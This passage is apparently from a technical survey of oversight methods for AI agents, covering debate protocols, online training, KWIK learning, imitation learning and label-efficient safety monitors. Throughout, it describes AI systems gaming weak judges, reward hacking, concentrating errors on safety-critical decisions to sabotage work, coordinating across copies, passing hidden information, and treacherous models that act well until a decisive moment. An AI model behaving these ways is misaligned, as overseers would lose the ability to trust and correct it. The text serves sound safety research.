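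In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead have Bob assign probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and Alice has to point out a probability that is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem and proves that, at equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly.

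The conditions are demanding. Alice must know the answers to all her subclaims, and her conclusion must not be too sensitive to any of them, on all but a fraction ε/s^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument and s measures its sensitivity to errors. With s = 4 and three levels, achieving an error rate of 0.1 percent requires these conditions to fail on fewer than one question in a million. The proof's limit on Bob's computing effort also contains a factor of more than a trillion in this case.

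*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a guarantee for each question instead of an average. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, which needs a majority to establish it. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the conclusion, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim if he picks one of the 66 at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and the rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive. The debate continues on the subclaim Bob picks, and after d levels a human judges one small claim. If Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/s at each level, a false answer loses with a probability of at least 1/s^d.

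With s = 4 and five levels, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer. About 4,700 debates, each ending in a human judgment, raise that chance to 99 percent, whereas checking the whole tree would take 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can only query human judgments does fundamentally better on such an argument. Christiano's question about primes fits their formula. Whether the total is even depends on both halves, so s = 2, and thirteen levels give 2^13 = 8,192, close to the 8,000 attempts it took to expose one error. Alice would need a less fragile argument to fix that scheme, because cleverer choices by Bob cannot fix it.

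Humans have far less to review if the debaters can find any flaw themselves. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits a judge must inspect then grows only logarithmically with the input's size. But real debaters have limited computing power, which is why obfuscated arguments are a problem.

Buhl and colleagues also need reliable judges, and they plan to train a model to simulate human ones. They expect random judging errors to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) casts doubt on this expectation by showing that noise in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. Simulating human judges may also be a problem, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges benefit from debate in a way that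 weaker models do not.

The best experimental evidence on these first two claims comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without debate, 74.7 percent with debate, and 77.3 percent with training on the correct answers.

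However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, so the researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. Even at the peak, a quarter of the answers were wrong. Many of those errors must reflect limited ability, but every incorrect answer counts in the safety case, and 25 percent is far above 0.1 percent.

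### What continued training adds

The third claim, that the error rate stays below a limit ε after release, depends on online training. The company submits every answer and action to debate and retrains the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. A system that pretended to be honest until its release would therefore face the same training pressure afterwards. Because the simulated judge reviews everything, the company also avoids the delay of random review. But training cannot remove errors that the judge does not recognise.

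Buhl and colleagues give the resulting regret bound as a constant times ρk√T + ρε′T. The first term comes from adapting, and the second from errors that remain even when training has succeeded. With k = 1, an ε′ of 0.1 percent and a million decisions, each term equals 1,000ρ. After 100 million decisions, the first is 10,000ρ and the second is 100,000ρ. The bound is not sublinear in T, so continued training cannot push the guaranteed average loss below ε′ρ per decision.

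This part of the argument has had less testing than debate itself. According to Amii, a Canadian AI institute, the statistician Linglong Kong will use a grant from the Institute's Alignment Project to test whether online fine-tuning can correct a model's behaviour in real time. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar protocols in production.

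### Where a thousand errors fall

For the fourth claim, the company must show that its setting can tolerate the agent's errors. An error rate of 0.1 percent over a million decisions means 1,000 errors. Whether these are tolerable depends on the setting as much as on the agent. Suppose 1,000 of the decisions are critical, such as whether to report a failed safety test. An error on a critical decision does 1,000 units of harm, and any other error does 1 unit. If the errors are random, about one falls on a critical decision, and the total harm is about 2,000 units. If the agent makes all its errors on critical decisions, the harm is a million units, 500 times as much. To keep the harm from such an agent to 2,000 units, the company could allow only two errors.

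The regret bound holds in both cases because it counts every error at the full stakes ρ, here 1,000 units, so it is useful only if even the most important decision matters little. UK AISI's alignment team acknowledged the problem in its 2025 research agenda, writing that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, but that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they occur.

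Buhl and colleagues assume this worst case, treating every error as the most harmful action available. They argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, a run contains ten bad actions on average, and if they fall at random, about one run in 290 contains at least 20. But over 100 runs the agent would make about 1,000 errors, and by concentrating them in groups of 20 it could sabotage 50 runs.

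Resetting the datacentre is supposed to prevent such coordination. But copies of the agent could coordinate without communicating between runs if they all followed the same rule, such as erring only in projects about safety. Buhl and colleagues concede this possibility. They also note that online training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause serious harm. Continued training could therefore support the claim about error rates while weakening the claim that single errors are tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for paying too little attention to managing hazards over a system's whole life.

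A low error rate also does not rule out harm that involves no false answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a debater whose reports need only be accurate within a margin. The debater can use that margin to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter and still win. The amount per round may be small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The Institute's agenda proposes work on "unexploitable search", which would make a model choose at random among valid answers so that it cannot pick the one that serves a hidden aim.

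Buhl and colleagues find it plausible that human judges err less often on severe matters. If so, the remaining errors would be mostly trivial and the worst-case calculation would be far too pessimistic, but a company would need evidence for this in its own setting.

### When one error is too many

Continued training cannot help with an action that must never happen, because the correction comes too late. Christiano considered this case in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, an overseer can look at any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and say whether it is catastrophic. The agent can't consult the overseer during a real episode, so all the checking has to happen beforehand. Later formal models of irreversible harm do allow the agent to ask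 for help during an episode.

If checking were unlimited, the developers could solve this by running the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever they found a catastrophic record, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections. But the search is impractical, since even 100 yes-or-no observations can occur in about 10^30 combinations.

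Christiano's practical substitute is a second AI that tries to invent situations in which the agent behaves catastrophically. If the second AI fails N times in a row, the real episode begins. With N = 1,000, an agent that behaves catastrophically in one of every thousand invented situations still passes 37 percent of the time. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees a genuine digital signature would pass every time if the second AI cannot forge one. Christiano saw serious problems with the method and did not think it could work on its own.

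In a comment on Christiano's 2019 repost of the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the overseer judges only outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, no such policy exists, because some environment shows an injured pedestrian whatever the car does. Developers must therefore either limit what the environment can do or have the overseer judge the agent's decisions. Christiano's definition is closer to judging decisions, since a record counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision on plausible observations. Shah suspected that this amounts to asking whether the agent knowingly caused harm, and so to training it to be robustly corrigible (reliably willing to accept human correction). He also doubted that catastrophes need separate treatment,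 because even a corrigible agent of low ability would know enough to avoid them in practice.

The Institute's agenda still includes searching for bad inputs, but it hopes to use the model's internals to help find them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that methods for reading a network might reveal the contexts in which it would behave badly, so that developers could train on those contexts before release. They also suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the agent carries out any of them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda lists both ideas as open problems, along with a bound on the largest harm that a system's remaining errors could cause.

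## Asking a human whenever plausible models disagree

Random review and continued training correct a system's errors only after it has made them. If the system could recognise inputs it might get wrong, it could ask a person about those before acting and handle the rest alone. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), usually shortened to KWIK, formally defines this idea.

In KWIK learning, an adversary picks the correct rule from a class the learner knows, then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", and it sees the label only if it answers "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is more than a set distance ε from the truth. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay within a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. KWIK learning suits oversight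 because nobody has to review the actions the learner handles alone, whereas the halving algorithm needs someone to notice each of its mistakes.

### From ten mistakes to 1,023 questions

The simplest KWIK learner, the enumeration algorithm, keeps a list of the rules that have matched every label so far, as the halving algorithm does. But it predicts only when all the listed rules agree, and otherwise requests the label. Each request removes at least one rule, because rules that disagree can't all be right. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes no mistakes and requests at most 1,023 labels, while the halving algorithm always predicts and makes at most ten mistakes.

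An adversary can force all 1,023 questions even for a simple class. Suppose each rule is one of 1,024 cutoffs on a grid of risk scores, and the scores arrive in order from the lowest. The first action is unsafe only under the lowest cutoff. The reviewer says it is safe, which removes that one rule, and each later answer removes one more. The halving algorithm would make at most one mistake on this sequence.

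For some classes the difference is much larger. Suppose an action is safe only if it meets every condition in some unknown subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions. Li and colleagues report that a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes while learning the subset, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^20 questions, about a million. Inconsistent reviewers also raise the number of questions. If they approve one type of action only some of the time, learning the probability of approval to within 5 percentage points, with 99 percent confidence, takes about 1,060 questions by the paper's formula.

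The limit on questions must hold even if no rule in the class is correct. In that case, the learner's predictions may be wrong even after it stops asking.

### What one permitted mistake saves

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) showed that a learner allowed one mistake can avoid most of the questions. In a simple version of the method, the learner follows the majority of the remaining rules if fewer than 32 disagree, and asks otherwise. Each question removes at least 32 of the 1,024 rules, so the learner asks at most 32 times before its mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and enumeration then needs at most about 32 more questions, for a total of about 64.

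The learner does better if it adjusts the threshold as the list shrinks. For N rules, it then needs about √(2N) questions, or 45 for 1,024 rules. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only two eggs to break.

A direct count confirms the formula. With q questions left, the learner can safely follow the majority if at most q + 1 rules disagree with it, because q questions would be enough to find the correct rule among those after a mistake. If more disagree, the learner asks and removes at least q + 2 rules. A learner that starts with 43 questions can therefore handle 3 + (3 + 4 + … + 45) = 1,035 rules, so 43 questions are enough for 1,024.

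When k mistakes are permitted, they give a general limit of (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) questions. The direct count also covers this case if the learner follows the majority whenever its remaining questions and mistakes would be enough to handle the minority.

| Mistakes allowed | Questions by the general formula | Questions by direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 43 |
| 2 | 30 | 16 |
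| 3 | 23 | 9 |

With a million rules, the learner needs up to 999,999 questions if it may make no mistakes, but only about 1,414 if it may make one. A company that can review 3,000 decisions could therefore answer all of the second learner's questions, but not necessarily all of the first's. However, this model assumes that the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction. If reviewers check only 1 percent of predictions at random, the second learner will make its one permitted mistake 100 times on average before anyone finds it. The learner that may make no mistakes avoids this problem because it needs the correct answer only when it asks.

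### Ambiguous data and malicious predictors

Alignment researchers took up the idea under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, lists it as one of eight research topics. The problem is how to make a system detect when its training data leave an answer open and refer only those cases to a person.

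They explain it with an old parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It performed so well that the researchers became suspicious, and they found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds. The network had learned to measure brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would ask for a label on the first bright picture of an American tank.

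As long as the right hypothesis is on the list, a wrong one can only waste the reviewers' time. The brightness hypothesis adds one question. But suppose the list contains brightness and the colour of the sky, and nothing about tanks. The two hypotheses could agree on every picture. The learner would then never ask a human, and it would mislabel every American tank in sunshine, with no limit on the number of errors. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the method depends on having a correct hypothesis. They added that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, and that a variant which tolerates some missing hypotheses can need exponentially many labels even for linear rules.

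Another option is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that includes the correct one about 95 percent of the time. It requires inputs that behave almost like independent draws from one distribution. Even then, the set would miss the correct answer about 50,000 times in a million decisions, which makes the method unsuitable for settings where one error could be too many.

A hypothesis could also be malicious. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor imagines n predictors of a human's answers. One is good, and the others may be "arbitrarily evil". To keep an evil predictor from planting a harmful question, Taylor's system takes questions only from the ordinary stream and answers each before receiving the next. If the predictors with good records disagree significantly, the system asks the human, returns the human's answer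 and rescores the predictors. Otherwise, it gives the predictors' consensus.

An evil predictor can still wait for a particular question and force the system to pause at a bad moment. If the answers are yes or no and the human is consistent, each bad predictor can do this only once, because the human's answer exposes it. A thousand predictors could then cause at most 999 pauses. Taylor hoped for a similar limit in the general case but had not proved one. To partly fix the timing problem, the system could search for questions likely to be disputed and ask them early, keeping the search too weak for the predictors to plant harmful questions.

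Small distortions are harder to prevent. In the version on Arbital's *Reliable prediction* page, the learner gives one of the trusted predictions whenever they all lie within ε of each other. If ε is one percentage point, an evil predictor could shift the probability of each yes-or-no answer by up to that much without the learner asking a human. Over a million answers, that would change as many as 10,000 of them.

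All these methods compare alternatives on a list, but a trained neural network does not come with one. This makes Christiano's question about 100,000 daily predictions and one human answer difficult. In *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, he considers using the predictor itself to generate questions it will answer badly. But a poor prediction may only mean that the human's answer was unpredictable, in which case the predictor learns little from it. Without access to the competing models inside the predictor, the overseer cannot tell which poor predictions reveal a bad model. Choosing questions at random still allows up to a million bad days.

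He also posed a harder version in which the questions form a tree, as in his example about primes. The tree contains about 10^30 questions, and the day counts as bad if the predictor would answer any of them unacceptably.

### Acting only as far as every plausible model allows

A person may decide differently when facing the same choice twice, so one surprising action does not rule out a model of that person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that allows for this while imitating a mentor (a "demonstrator" in the paper) in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory relied on repeated episodes, which does not suit a driving agent that has only one car and cannot replace it after a crash.

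The learner starts with a class of candidate models of the mentor and a prior weight for each. Each model gives a probability for every possible action and may use the whole history so far. Each time the mentor acts, the learner multiplies every model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Before each step, the learner ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the mentor to act instead.

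Suppose an agent can approve a payment, refuse it or refer it to a manager. One model predicts that the mentor would take these actions with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, and another predicts 50, 40 and 10 percent. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, here 50, 20 and 10 percent, and asks the mentor the remaining 20 percent of the time. Now add a third model that gives a 100 percent probability to the mentor sending the money to a different account. The agent now always asks, because the first two models give that action zero probability and the third gives zero to the other three. A bad model can therefore stop the agent from acting alone, but it can't make the agent do something to which a good model on the list gives zero probability.

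#### How safe the learner is

The safety guarantee depends on the learner never dropping the true model of the mentor. If that model has prior weight w, the probability that the learner ever drops it is at most α/w. With 1,024 equally weighted models and α = 0.01/1,024, this bound is 1 percent.

As long as the true model remains among the plausible ones, the learner's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the mentor's. The mentor may also take the action when asked, so if the learner asks with probability θ, the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the mentor were in charge. For a ten-step disaster with a 10 percent chance of asking at each step, the factor is at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6. The bound assumes the world responds the same way whoever chooses the action.

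Over long runs these factors multiply, and the general theorem is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues define a quantity S = A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions. If an event has probability p over t steps with the mentor in charge, then the probability that it happens under the learner, with the true model still on the list, is at most about

t²S / (ln(t²S/p))³,

leaving out some smaller corrections. As p falls towards zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. In the example with 1,024 models and two actions, S is about 5 × 10^19. For a run of 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about one in a number with 163 million digits.

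The theorem is therefore useful in practice mainly for things the mentor would never do. For these, p is zero and so is the bound, and the only remaining risk is the 1 percent chance that the true model drops out. This is true however harmful the event is, whereas a regret bound holds only if the loss from a single step is limited. Cohen and colleagues consider this a major advantage, since people may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something.

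#### How often it asks

Under the theorem on questions, if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an infinite run, the expected total is at most S. This does not limit the number of questions. If the learner asks with probability 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but it asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stops asking altogether. In the example with 1,024 models, the theorem would allow it to ask at each of the first 5 × 10^19 steps.

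In practice the learner can do far better than this. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 candidate models and α = 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, the learner made about 487 queries on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. S is about 2 × 10^50 here, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for this simulation. The simulation was also an easy case, because the true model was in the class, requests arrived at random, and no model was built to behave well until an important moment.

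The limit on asking holds as long as the prior gives the true model some positive weight, but the safety guarantee also requires α to be well below that weight. Developers therefore have to estimate the prior weight of a model they do not know, and the paper offers no general method for this. If they make α ten times smaller as a precaution, S becomes a thousand times larger.

Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that the true model gains weight before the learner takes over. This works if many wrong models make bad predictions early, but not if each differs from the mentor at only one later moment.

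### Deceptive models, missing models and the cost of computing

Michael Cohen presented the paper in a 2021 AI Alignment Forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the danger that training selects a model that has its own aims and predicts well until a false prediction would serve them.

Christiano questioned whether the number of questions could ever be acceptable. Suppose there are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, unknown to the learner, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad model disagrees with the rest. The learner sees one model disagreeing with all the others on every decision, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and w could be unimaginably small for a detailed model of a person.

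Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this example, and that the paper's bound was worse. But he thought the example unrealistic at the start of learning, when most wrong models would fail on ordinary data and each observation would eliminate a large share of them. Later, the important quantity is the treacherous models' weight relative to the correct one. Cohen also expected many treacherous models to err at the same valuable moments, so that one question would expose them together. Christiano objected that if the learner is likely to ask at such a moment, a competent treacherous model would do better to err at another.

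Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a way to make the number of questions depend on that ratio of weights. Suppose the malicious models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. The learner answers yes or no without asking only if one answer leads by more than ε in weight, or if no remaining model supports the other. Malicious models cannot produce such a lead by themselves. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1 percent and δ at 0.01 percent, that is a little over 100 questions, compared with about 10,000 for a method that depends on 1/δ.

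Christiano accepted this for mentors whose answers never vary, but he saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 (about 10^30) or more. He would not be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, an honest model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the true answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it. The method's practical value depends on this question, and neither had evidence that could settle it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) still takes the optimistic side and responds to six arguments that advanced imitation learners could cause human extinction, including one of Christiano's.

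The true model may also be missing from the models the learner consults. In the same discussion, Koen Holtman described ten billion equally weighted models. All except the true one behave well until the mentor is distracted, then kill the mentor. With α set to 1 in 10,000, the learner keeps only 10,000 models. The true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, so the learner almost certainly kills the mentor without asking. Its later requests for help would get no reply, and it would treat that silence as the mentor's chosen behaviour.

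Cohen's answer was to make α small enough. If α is below one in ten billion, all the models stay on the list and the true one prevents the killing. Questions become rare over time, but the learner still asks when the treacherous models turn. However, an α this small pushes S above 10^41, even with only two possible actions.

No choice of α helps if the true model is not in the class. The paper acknowledges that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real person. It says the learner would plausibly still be safe if the closest model in the class makes bad events unlikely, but it has no theorem for this.

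Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", doubted that real training could produce a list of plausible models. Gradient descent searches locally and returns one network, the one that performs well and is easiest to find, and nothing guarantees that there will be an honest alternative to compare it with. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking a human when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they could all be wrong together. When another commenter raised the same worry, Cohen agreed and claimed a solution only "for idealized Bayesian reasoning". Christiano pointed out that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis at a time, so Kosoy's method would multiply the computation for each decision by about ε/δ. In the example with a little over 100 questions,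 every decision would need about 100 times as much.

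## A safety monitor that may ask for a fixed share of labels

When a learner requests a human label every time its models disagree, nobody knows in advance how many labels it will need. Most companies have a fixed review budget, perhaps 3,000 reviews for a million actions, and want to know how well a monitor can perform within it. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) answered this in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* for a learner that chooses among N fixed rules, none of which has to be right. They credit the problem, called label-efficient prediction, to Helmbold and Panizza.

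### Estimating every loss from a few labels

The monitor runs Hedge, but after each of n decisions it asks for the label only with probability ε = m/n, where m is the number of labels the company can afford. If it doesn't ask, it leaves the weights unchanged. If it does, it uses the label to determine which rules were wrong, then divides each rule's loss by ε before updating the weights. At a query rate of 1 percent, one observed error therefore counts as 100.

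This division makes the estimates unbiased. Suppose a rule is wrong about some action. The monitor records a loss of 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so the expected recorded loss is ε × 1/ε = 1, which is the true loss. If the rule is right, the monitor records 0 either way. Each rule's estimated total loss therefore equals its true total on average, although the monitor receives only one label in a hundred.

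The monitor must choose which labels to request unpredictably, as with Christiano's random reviews. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi explain in their textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), that a forecaster with few labels cannot achieve anything of interest unless it randomises its queries.

The estimates are unbiased but noisy, because a single recorded loss can be as large as 1/ε. In the proof, this noise raises the second term of Hedge's regret bound from ηn/8 to ηn/(2ε), while the first term remains (ln N)/η. With the best learning rate η, the expected regret is at most

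n√(2 ln N / m).

For an average regret of 0.01 with 32 rules, the formula requires about 69,000 labels, whether the stream has a million actions or a hundred million. But the total number of errors still grows with the stream. An average regret of 0.01 means up to 10,000 more errors than the best rule over a million actions, and up to a million more over a hundred million. With only 3,000 labels for a million actions, the bound is 48,000 extra errors, compared with about 1,300 for Hedge when it sees every label.

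The bound holds on average over the monitor's coin tosses, so a single run can do worse. The textbook also gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability. With that probability set to 99 percent, 69,000 labels guarantee an average regret of at most 0.084.

### What no method can avoid

No method can do substantially better in the worst case. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) quotes the lower bound from the 2005 paper as a constant times n√(ln(N − 1)/m). This bound applies to every forecaster that sees at most m labels, however it chooses them.

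The proof for two rules shows why. One rule always answers "safe" and the other always answers "unsafe". The adversary secretly picks which one will be right slightly more than half the time, then sets each correct label by tossing a coin with that bias. For a budget of 3,000 labels, the bias is about half a percentage point. Each label is such weak evidence that a forecaster that has seen 3,000 of them still favours the wrong rule at least 28 percent of the time. The regret is then at least 0.14n/√m, or about 2,600 errors in a million actions.

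The upper and lower bounds have the same form but very different constants. The lower bound shows only that an average regret of 0.01 requires about 200 labels, so a monitor might manage with far fewer than 69,000, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Under both bounds, halving the average regret takes four times as many labels. Castro and colleagues add that a forecaster needs labels on a constant share of the rounds for its regret to grow only with √n, as it does with full feedback.

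The guarantee allows 48,000 more bad decisions in a million than the best rule makes, largely because it doesn't assume that some rule is always right. If one of the 32 rules were always right, the halving algorithm with random review of 0.3 percent of the actions would allow about 1,700 bad decisions in a million.

### When a query replaces the decision

So far, the monitor has acted in every round and sometimes also asked for the label. In practice, a cheap monitor often either decides a case or passes it to a human or a stronger model, and nobody checks the cases it decides itself. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement.

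As in other forms of conformal prediction, the monitor outputs a set of possible labels, called a prediction set. A classifier gives each label a probability, and the set contains every label whose probability is within a chosen threshold, between 0 and 1, of the highest. If the classifier gives a prompt a 50 percent probability of being safe, 35 percent of being a privacy violation and 10 percent of being misinformation, a threshold of 0 produces a set containing only "safe", and a threshold of 0.2 adds "privacy violation". A threshold of 1 always produces the full list of labels.

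Coverage is the share of all rounds on which the monitor outputs a set that contains the right label. A query counts as a failure because the monitor outputs no set on that round. A monitor could get high coverage by always listing every label, so the sets must also be small to be useful. Skalse and colleagues combine the two aims in a reward. A query earns 0, as does a set that misses the right label. A set that contains the right label earns 1 − m(1 − β), where m is now the threshold and the developer chooses β. With β = 0.75, a correct set earns 1 at a threshold of 0, 0.95 at 0.2 and 0.75 at 1.

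The algorithm treats each threshold as one of Hedge's rules and keeps a running score for it. On each round it proceeds as follows:

1. With probability ε it queries the label. It then works out the reward R that each threshold would have earned, and adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to that threshold's score.
2. Otherwise it draws a threshold at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(η × score), and outputs the corresponding set. It adds 1 to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

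On average, each score rises by (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R, the true reward. For example, at a query rate of 1 percent, a threshold that would have earned 0.95 gains 1 point in each round without a query and loses 4 points in each round with one, which averages to 0.95.

A higher query rate reduces the noise in these scores but sacrifices more rounds. Over T rounds, queries cost up to εT in reward, while noise costs roughly √(T/ε). In a stream of a million prompts, a 1 percent query rate makes both costs about 10,000. At 0.1 percent, the noise would cost about 32,000, and at 10 percent, the queries would cost 100,000. The best rate is therefore about T^(−1/3), and with M thresholds the expected regret is at most

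T^(2/3) × (2√(ln M) + 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than T^(2/3) in this setting, unless β is 1 and the full list is as good as any other set. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, report the same rate as the general limit for games in which getting information uses up a round, but also prove lower regret when losses vary little over time.

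The regret bound leads directly to a bound on coverage. A monitor that always used a threshold of 1 would earn β on every round, so the best fixed threshold earns at least βT. The algorithm earns at least βT minus its regret. Since it can earn no more than 1 on a round where its set contains the right label, there must be at least that many such rounds. Expected coverage is therefore at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

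This holds for any classifier and against any oblivious adversary, even one who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but not against an adaptive adversary.

### The WildGuardMix experiment

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection that includes both ordinary prompts to language models and adversarial ones, which disguise a request to get it past a safeguard. The monitor had to classify each prompt as safe or as one of 13 types of risk, such as privacy violations, misinformation and malicious use. It used DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on 10,719 ordinary prompts and no adversarial ones. On a separate test set, the classifier's accuracy was 0.785 for ordinary prompts and 0.591 for adversarial ones.

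They then ran the monitor ten times each on a stream of 8,584 ordinary prompts and a stream of 6,404 adversarial prompts. It requested labels for about 5 percent of the prompts, or roughly 420 per run in the ordinary stream and 345 in the adversarial one. Measured coverage stayed above the theoretical bound throughout. In the adversarial stream with β = 0.75, using 64 thresholds instead of 8 lowered coverage from 0.776 to 0.721 and reduced the average set size from 5.75 labels to 2.99.

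The table sets these results beside the guarantee for the same β, and adds the guarantee for a million prompts.

| Prompts | Thresholds | Share queried | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,404 adversarial | 8 | 5.4% | 0.54 | 0.776 |
| 6,404 adversarial | 32 | 5.4% | 0.50 | roughly 0.72 to 0.78 |
| 6,404 adversarial | 64 | 5.4% | 0.48 | 0.721 |
| 8,584 ordinary | 32 | 4.9% | 0.52 | – |
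| 1,000,000 | 32 | 1.0% | 0.70 | – |

At the scale of the experiment, the guarantee is weak. The theorem guarantees 50 percent, but if the monitor had always named only the classifier's most likely label, it would have been right on about 59 percent of the adversarial prompts without asking for any labels. However, the theorem would hold even if the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The guarantee is also an average over runs. For a single run, the paper's bound at 99 percent confidence gives no guarantee for 6,404 prompts and guarantees coverage of about 0.60 for a million.

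The guarantee is more useful over a million prompts, but it still allows nearly 300,000 failures, of which about 10,000 are queries. Bringing guaranteed coverage to within one percentage point of β would take about 105 million prompts and 223,000 queries. A developer who knows the length of the stream can set β higher to compensate, but the reward then favours small sets less strongly. No theorem limits the size of the sets, because the right label could always be the one the classifier ranks least likely.

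Slow reviewers weaken the guarantee further. If a label can arrive up to 1,000 prompts late, Skalse and colleagues suggest rotating the prompts among 1,000 copies of the algorithm. In a stream of a million prompts, each copy handles only 1,000 and has to query 10 percent of them, and guaranteed coverage falls from 0.70 to 0.28.

### The comparison with full feedback

Skalse and colleagues compared their method with adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. That method receives the right label after every prediction. It makes later sets more inclusive if the set missed the label, and slightly less inclusive if the set contained it. With a coverage target of 90 percent, the correction after a miss is nine times as large as the correction after a success, so the two balance when nine sets in ten contain the right label. Like the query-based method,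 it does not need the stream to resemble earlier data.

In this comparison, the query-based monitor used 32 thresholds, while adaptive conformal inference could choose any threshold and started from 2,141 labeled ordinary prompts. As expected, adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at the same coverage. Skalse and colleagues found the difference surprisingly small, given that their query-based monitor received only about one label in twenty.

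This is encouraging for anyone with few reviewers, but the streams were easier than the ones the theorem allows. The researchers shuffled the prompts in each stream, so the monitor faced one stable mixture during deployment. The shift from ordinary to adversarial prompts happened between training and deployment. They did test a sudden shift on images, with 10,000 normal pictures followed by 20,000 altered ones. Coverage fell when the altered pictures began, but soon recovered and stayed above the bound.

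### Choosing which cases to query

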